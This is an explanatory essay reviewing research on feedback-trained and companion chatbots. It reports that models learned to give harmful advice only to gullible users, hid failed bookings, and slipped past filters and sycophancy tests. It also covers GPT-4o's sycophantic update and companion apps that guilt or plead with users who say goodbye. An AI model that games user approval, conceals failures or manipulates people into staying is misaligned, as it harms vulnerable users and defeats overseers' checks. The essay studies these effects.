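Real people in therapy would often think better of a chatbot that told them a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users were gameable, meaning that harmful tactics could win positive feedback from them, while the others approved of sound advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, like those a product with a memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent.

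Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful replies, while behaving normally with the other 98%. The researchers tested the trained model with two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife, identical except for their character traits. The model encouraged the independent one to explore the causes of his anger, and told the gullible one to yell more often.

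A chatbot can get higher average ratings by validating only gameable users, as an invented example shows. Suppose gameable users rate validation 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that always validates averages 2.14, one that always gives sound advice averages 7.92, and one that validates only the gameable users and gives everyone else sound advice averages 8.02.

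The gain is small, but it depends on knowing who is who. If $p$ is the probability that a user is gameable, validating that user pays when

$$9p + 2(1-p) > 4p + 8(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is above about 0.55. A chatbot that knows nothing about its users can only put $p$ at 0.02, so it does best by giving everyone sound advice. Notes that reveal a gullible user can raise $p$ above the threshold. In this example, personalisation turns a harmless chatbot into a harmful one without any change in how people give feedback.

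The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other cues, this time making half of the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their later messages. It often misjudged which users were gameable, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

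In a blog post about the paper, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable users in the training data matters more than their share. If so, large products would be more exposed than small ones. The researchers set the share at 2% in their experiment. At that rate, 10 million of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 would have been gameable, but nobody has measured the real share.

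Some users already rewarded the wrong behaviour, so the chatbot, unlike the recommenders that tampered with their users, could gain approval without changing anyone.

### Fixes that moved the problem

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers had more success using GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with a list of written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

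In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model still avoided giving bad news. When a user wanted a pass for an international film festival and the tool failed, the model didn't mention the failure and suggested that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring and that the user could try a shorter film first. A user might never suspect this advice, whereas they would eventually discover a false booking. Carroll (2024), in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compares fixing such behaviour to whack-a-mole, because training still rewards manipulation after each fix.

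In an appendix to the 2024 preprint, Williams and colleagues explain that the judge could see the failed tool call and had been told that hiding such errors was deceptive. It still missed many of the subtler replies.

Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy and politics settings. The judge identified and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned the behaviour. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting nearly every therapy conversation. The team's explanation is that slightly indulgent replies were mild enough to pass and consistently scored higher than firmer ones, so training pushed the model further towards indulgence. If that is right, a company that deletes harmful examples would also have to make sure that, among the acceptable replies, the slightly worse ones do not consistently score higher.

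The same judge might work better after training, as a filter that blocks harmful replies before users see them. It could have blocked most of the harmful therapy and politics replies, but it would have missed many of the others.

### Tests that missed the behaviour

Harmful training would matter less if companies could detect its effects before release. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models three public tests. Two measure sycophancy. In one, the user suggests an answer to a quiz question, and in the other, the user asks for feedback on work they claim to like or dislike. The third test measures toxic language. Lower scores are better.

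| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The model trained with added safety examples beat the original on all three tests. A company that relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety examples worked, but the model still gave harmful advice in therapy conversations.

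The tests contain quiz questions and essays, without any sign that the user is gullible or in distress. A model that misbehaves only when such signs are present will pass. Running the same tests with a vulnerable user's notes attached might reveal more, but the tester would need to know which signs matter. Outsiders would struggle to identify these because they do not have the conversations the company used to train its model.

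Asking a model to explain itself was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it sometimes described exploiting the user's weakness, but more often argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. Even when told that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die from taking methamphetamine, it recommended the drug and wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The researchers had not trained it on written reasoning. The prompt that produced these explanations was extreme, so they are weak evidence about what caused the replies.

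### How realistic the simulated users are

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, since real booking tools do not fail every time and harmful choices do not always feel good afterwards. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They argue that the result matters as long as some small group of real people gives feedback of this kind. They expect such a group to exist because people like agreement, often rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and cannot see everything a chatbot has done.

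I find this convincing for the booking setting, where anyone might thank a chatbot for a reservation that does not exist, but less so for therapy. The simulated gameable users consistently approved of validation, but real people are more erratic, and most never rate a response. Their feedback might be too noisy for a model to learn to target users so precisely.

The team did not experiment on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human judgements taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. This result supports the general mechanism, but in a setting with much lower stakes.

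The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, since looking further ahead should make manipulation more rewarding. This did not noticeably increase harm, but they attribute the result to unstable training.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users found the updated model sycophantic and soon complained that it called them geniuses and praised poor ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, which removed much of the problem, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

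OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose that the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the flattering reply wins when

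$$0.6 + 0.8w > 0.8 + 0.5w$$

or when $w$ is above about 0.67. Below that, the model learns to be honest even though users prefer flattery. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse what it learns, and so can several small changes that each looked harmless when tested alone.

OpenAI's tests before release looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

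*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes that choice in more detail. Engineers had built many versions of the update and tried a handful on users. People preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures.

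OpenAI was choosing among whole models, whereas Chai's filter had chosen among four replies. Like A/B tests of feeds, such selection can favour whatever brings people back, even if OpenAI never trained a model on return visits.

### What the update shows about cause

The episode shows that real users can prefer a sycophantic model in a test, and that approval and return visits can look good while a product gets worse by its maker's standards. It is weaker evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries make a firmer claim, reporting that teams at the company concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

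The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it cannot explain the flattery in March. OpenAI could settle the matter by training and comparing two versions of the model that differ only in the signal, but it doesn't report such a test in either of its accounts.

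The episode also does not show that ChatGPT learned to pick out vulnerable people. The April version flattered users in general, including some who were mocking it, which helps to explain why OpenAI heard about the problem so quickly. A model that flattered only a gullible 2% of users would have drawn fewer complaints and might still be in use.

Such a group is easy to miss in an average. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them, too few to change average approval much. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

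Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some families have sued OpenAI. These cases are a serious concern, but they cannot show how much the chatbot contributed and how much was due to an illness that led someone to use it more. The April version was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain crises that developed over months.

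### Where sycophancy comes from

Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is only one possible source of sycophancy. Language models first learn from human writing, in which people often agree with one another, and then from human preferences. Williams and colleagues cite earlier studies that found some evidence that training on preferences contributes to sycophancy, but they think it is unclear how much. Their Llama model often agreed with users about politics before they trained it on simulated ratings.

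Paid annotators can also reward flattery, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Feedback from users removes this limit, because the person rating the chatbot has also been talking to it, perhaps for months.

Memory could therefore make sycophancy worse. OpenAI reported that memory had done so in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. This is roughly what we would expect if memory mattered mainly for a minority of users. Sycophancy also doesn't require memory, since the simulated chatbot could infer people's politics from the wording of a single question.

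Sycophancy is most dangerous in emotional conversations, where thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are probably also least reliable. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet can see at once whether the formula works, but someone who is furious with a colleague may welcome a reply that takes their side, and rate it long before they discover the consequences of following it. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

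### What OpenAI says it optimises

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Days later it said it would also test for sycophancy before launches and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

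When OpenAI's product team began tracking daily and weekly use of ChatGPT in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it. By November 2025, OpenAI was describing its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

OpenAI remained under pressure to raise use after the rollback. In August 2025, it changed the default model to GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI let users choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

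A target for daily users gives managers a reason to prefer a version like HH even when testers object to it. It does not mean that OpenAI trains its models on return visits, and a company can also meet such a target by making a better product. Long-term satisfaction would be a better target if OpenAI measured it by asking people, weeks later, whether the chatbot's advice had turned out well. If OpenAI only counted return visits over a longer period, a chatbot that people kept consulting because it always took their side would still score highly.

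## Companion chatbots and the gap between wanting and liking

A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant, and the company sells that relationship. Apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when people talk for longer and come back. Return visits are especially hard to interpret here, because people go back to friends who make them feel guilty for leaving as well as to friends whose company they enjoy.

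### Replies to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and more often in longer conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still send another reply.

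The team audited six popular apps to see how they respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each one was emotionally manipulative. They classed 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation.

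The team then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied neutrally or with a manipulative message copied from the audit. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, attributed to a fictional company's app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

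| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed after goodbye | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
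| Grabs the user's arm (in role play) | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people significantly longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, measures the number of messages sent, and it is so large partly because people who got the neutral reply sent hardly any. Even the most effective tactic kept people only 82 seconds longer.

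The researchers also told participants to say goodbye after 15 minutes, so nobody had a reason of their own to leave, such as dinner or sleep, to weigh against Jessie's reply. Real users might be harder to keep talking for that reason, or easier if they have known their companion for months. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, but neither is long enough to test a real attachment.

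### Curiosity, anger and manners

Participants rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, including whether they expected to enjoy continuing the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether a tactic increased a feeling, and whether people who felt it more strongly engaged more. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed for the "one more thing". Anger helped to explain why people who got any of the five manipulative replies sent more messages and words, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry people complained and then left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

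The experiment that varied the length of the conversation gives the clearest comparison. Expected enjoyment was about 57 out of 100 whether Jessie's reply was neutral or promised one more thing, but curiosity was about 68 with the promise and 51 without it. The promise made people more curious about what came next without making them expect to enjoy it more, which looks like a small everyday case of wanting without liking.

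However, curiosity accounted for only six or seven of the extra seconds in that experiment. If the total effect was similar to the 82 seconds in the first one, most of it has another explanation, and politeness is a good candidate. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot as they left. When a friend mentions having one more thing to say, people usually ask what it is. A chatbot that relies on this is exploiting a social habit, which may have little to do with reward.

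### What the tactics cost the company

Pleading and grabbing the user's arm made people much more inclined to abandon the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved a lawsuit. The "one more thing" reply had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The tactic that held people longest was therefore also the least likely to provoke these reactions against the company. But these ratings come from people who imagined using an app and read a single exchange, and a real user who heard the same teaser every night might tire of it.

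The audit does not show that engagement optimisation produced the replies. If companies had selected replies for keeping people after a goodbye, the "one more thing" reply should be the most common, but it made up only 16% of the manipulative ones. The mildest complaint about leaving was twice as common and kept people for less than half as long. Chai, whose makers described in 2023 how they trained chatbots to prolong conversations and bring users back, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps. This evidence is weak because the team tested only one wording of each tactic, and companies may care more about whether people return the next day.

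These replies may have other sources. Language models learn from fiction, which often portrays clingy lovers. On several of the apps, the team talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, so a possessive reply may come from one written to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training.

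### Relationships that are hard to leave

Manipulation when a user says goodbye may be only part of a longer pattern. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, nearly all aged 18 to 25, for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026). Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" in the product's interest and against the user's.

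In one pattern, the companion seeks care from the user. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately tried to find out what was wrong. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, however often she swore that she did. In a much worse case, a controlling companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end their relationship. She had not known when she chose it that another user had based the character on a figure in a novel who had a mental illness.

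The clearest link to money came from a woman whose companion would block her during arguments, so she had to win him back. She said arguments quickly used up the app's fixed number of free daily messages, after which she had to pay. Arguments therefore make the company money, whether or not anyone designed them to.

Chen and Hiniker write that these systems "are designed to" keep users, but interviews with users can't establish what designers intended. Several participants were in relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, which their makers do not sell as romantic partners. The sample is tiny, and some participants had already posted about their relationships online. Participants chose which conversations to share, so the study shows that these patterns occur but not how often. Some participants valued the relationship. One, who is autistic, thought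 his companion was well worth $40 because it helped his mental health.

### Relationship-seeking as a dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth and kept everything else the same, to isolate the effect of warmth on people. They worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and adjusted an existing model, Llama-3.1-70B, to be more "relationship-seeking" or less so. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows interest in the relationship.

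They could have written instructions telling the model to be warm, but a user can talk a model out of its instructions. They used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, $h$. A steering vector $v$ is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add at one layer of the model:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The team found $v$ using thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much of $v$ is added. At 0 the model behaves normally, at 0.5 the team adds half of the vector, and at −1 they subtract all of it, which makes the model formal and distant. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner, the steered versions barely changed, while models with written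 instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale.

Sycophancy also rose with the dose, from 37% on the team's tests at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but some of the apparent effect of warmth may still be due to flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each got one of five doses at random: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The team also randomly assigned them to talk about either their emotional lives or government policy, and to a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

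The table compares people who had the warm models (doses above 0) with people who had the cold ones (doses below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm models compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
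| Wanting to consult the AI between sessions, and acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Kirk and colleagues treat the engagement ratings as a measure of liking, and the sadness and future intentions as signs of wanting. The warm models lost much of their advantage in liking over the month. Sadness at the end of each week, which the team calls separation distress, increased for everyone over the same period, and it increased faster with the warm models. The team concludes that wanting and liking diverged.

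### How far liking and wanting came apart

The gap in liking narrowed because ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, the warm models became only about 3 points less engaging on a 100-point scale. More than half of the narrowing happened because people came to like the cold models more.

The change in wanting was also small. Separation distress rose by an extra 0.61 points a week for each additional unit of dose. The warm and cold groups were 1.5 units apart on average, so the gap between them widened by less than 3 points from the first week to the last. Most of the overall rise came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. That changed what the question measured, since participants may have been sad to lose the conversations without having craved them.

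The team also tried to measure attachment by what people did. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to their AI. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. But people with warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because goodbyes were also common at the coldest dose.

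Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people. For 23%, distress rose while liking fell, which the team treats as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one extra person fell into this group for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by one point counts the same as someone who grew bored with the model but couldn't give it up.

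The researchers scheduled and paid for every session, so the trial has no record of people returning to the chatbot by choice, which would be a sign of wanting. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, came closer to testing for wanting. They had 183 people either chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up four weeks later.

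In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, describes the results of the institute's longitudinal studies as "addiction-like patterns". That description is stronger than the evidence in the paper supports. Kirk and colleagues write that severe dependency means pursuing something despite harm, and suggest that heavy use of companions may be better understood as crowding out healthier activities.

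### Comparison with friendship

Kirk and colleagues raise the objection that novelty also fades in good friendships and marriages while attachment grows, and nobody calls that dependency. They answer that healthy attachment deepens because the relationship gives people something of value. In their trial, people felt less understood by the AI and less connected to it as the weeks passed, particularly with the warm models, and a month of use had no measurable effect on their wellbeing.

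The first half of this answer is weaker than it sounds. Feelings of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, but they fell with the cold models too, and people with warm models still felt much better understood over the month. People might also tire of repetitive ten-minute conversations with a human stranger if a researcher set the schedule.

The evidence on wellbeing is stronger. The team measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the trial. Warm models made no detectable difference to emotional health compared with cold ones. The plausible range was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but tiny effects. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm model, but this benefit shrank over the month.

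Everyone in the main trial talked to a chatbot, though, so this comparison shows only that warmth added nothing. Comparing these participants with the single-session group is less reliable because the team did not randomly assign people to the two studies. The trial also does not show that a new human friend would have done better in four weeks.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied first-year university students for two weeks. The 296 students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with an AI friend designed to be supportive, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). The chatbot eased loneliness no more than the journal did. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404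 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

This supports Kirk and colleagues' answer, because a human relationship of similar length and intensity did help. However, the students had just arrived at university, and a fellow student can become a friend to have lunch with, so the trial doesn't show that the messages themselves were better. It also didn't track liking and wanting, so early human friendships may show the same fading novelty and growing attachment. The most defensible reading is that people became mildly attached to something that did them no measurable good, which is a reason for concern but much milder than addiction.

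### What an optimiser would choose

Researchers chose the chatbots' level of warmth in these trials, and no system was used to find the level that would keep people engaged. The results therefore show how a relationship-seeking chatbot affects its users, but not whether optimising for engagement would produce such a chatbot.

Engagement ratings, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5. People liked the warmest models less, perhaps because emotional displays and claims of lived experience seem creepy coming from a machine. A company that trained on users' ratings would presumably push its chatbot towards the middle of the range.

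Commercial chatbots may already be close to that level. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and found that scores had risen by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28. Training on approval could explain the rise, but so could companies deciding that customers prefer a friendly product.

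Kirk and colleagues warn that ratings from single conversations overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. They are right, but ratings after a month still favoured the warm models by 4 points. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have taken about twelve more sessions to disappear. The ratings conflict more sharply with other measures, since the warm models were no more helpful and did not improve wellbeing.

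Memory mattered less than earlier work on chatbots might suggest. Participants easily noticed whether their model remembered them, but memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. Warm models seemed more personalised even without memory, which may be why adding it changed so little. This result is consistent with the experiment in which a chatbot learned through training to single out gullible users, because Kirk and colleagues only gave their model summaries of earlier conversations and told it to use them.

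Warmth changed people's beliefs about AI more than it changed their wellbeing. Participants with warm models rated them 14.5 points closer to a friend than a tool. After a month, their belief that AI systems in general are conscious was also 4.9 points stronger, though most still doubted it. A single session did not have this effect. Someone who thinks a chatbot may have feelings will presumably find it harder to ignore its pleas to stay.

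### Relief from loneliness

The most favourable evidence comes from De Freitas's own group. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The 2024 version describes a week-long experiment in which people were less lonely after each daily session than before it, by 7.6 points from a starting average of 36.6. They also underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Loneliness fell gradually in the control group too, perhaps because people found the researchers' daily check-ins comforting.

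These results are compatible with the disappointing ones because De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately before and after a conversation, while Li and colleagues looked for a change after two weeks. A chatbot could relieve loneliness every evening without making someone less lonely over time. That relief is valuable, particularly for people with nobody else to talk to.

Longer trials have mostly found no average effect. Guingrich and Graziano found that three weeks with a companion chatbot did not significantly change people's social health or relationships. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. Chen and Hiniker cite another randomised experiment in which companions took time and energy away from human relationships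 for some groups.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest trials, with 981 people over four weeks. They varied whether people talked to the chatbot by text or voice, and what they talked about. The revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects from any of these conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. The trial didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so this may simply be because lonely people talk to chatbots more, though news reports often treat it as evidence that heavy use makes people lonely.

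Taking chatbots away from people avoids this problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 active ChatGPT users were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use. The evidence is not overwhelming, since chance alone would produce a difference in loneliness this large about 3% of the time, and people who give something up may expect to feel better for it.

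Of these people, 84% used ChatGPT most often to get work done, rather than as a companion. When they couldn't ask the chatbot, some asked other people for help, which Zhao and colleagues think explains part of the result. A chatbot could therefore leave people lonelier just by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague, without pleading, flattering or exploiting any reward response.

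## Personalised persuasion, and how argument differs from exploiting a response

A chatbot that answers people's questions can also change their minds, and it may learn more about them the longer they use it. Personalised persuasion means fitting a message to what the persuader knows about the recipient. People fear it, much as they fear engagement-optimised feeds, because a machine might find out what works on each individual. Researchers now have fairly good estimates of how much more persuasive personal data makes an argument, but those estimates do not easily apply to rewards, because arguments and rewards affect people differently.

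### What personal data add

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran four studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads, one for people high on a personality trait and one for people low on it. The prompts were as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The 120 participants rated which ad in each pair was more effective. The more extraverted they were, the more they favoured the ad written for extraverts. The same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness, but not agreeableness. The effects were smaller when the team repeated the study with 471 people. For each standard deviation of extraversion, preference for the extravert's ad was 0.29 standard deviations stronger, compared with 0.40 in the first study.

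This design favours personalisation because it compares a well-matched ad with one written for the opposite sort of person. An advertiser would want to know whether the matched ad beats a good ad written for everybody. The ratings also measure how persuasive an ad seems, not whether it changes anyone's mind. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) also relies on such ratings. In that study, people rated real political ads from Facebook as more persuasive when the text suited their own openness to experience.

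In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political proposition for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

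GPT-4 with personal data about the people it debated raised the odds that they would agree more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with human opponents who had no such data. Leaving out ties, this means personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human without the data 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the data than without it.

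Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data. The article originally reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) replaced that result in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, the data raised the odds by 48.7%, but the plausible range ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

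*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. The researchers trained others on data that also included nine demographic and political facts. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, about a twentieth of the 9.4-point effect of the average persuasive conversation. No method of personalising added more than 1 point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes the wider evidence as mixed, with gains of about 3 percentage points in some studies and little or nothing in others.

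Newer trials use richer data. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that received data on people's heart rate and pupil size. Each of 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the data and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session. Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the data and 2.33 without. Afterwards, the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but fatigue could also explain the change, because every participant was told at the same point.

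People's opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's when it had the data. The data may not be responsible, because the chatbot without it also lacked the instructions to judge the person's state. The chatbot without the data also asked more questions. On average, 92% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 68% for the chatbot with the data. A chatbot that asserts more and asks less might be more persuasive even without the data.

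Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations, had a profile of the person from a questionnaire, or had neither. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, more than personalisation did. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that memory did not make a chatbot more appealing. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice.

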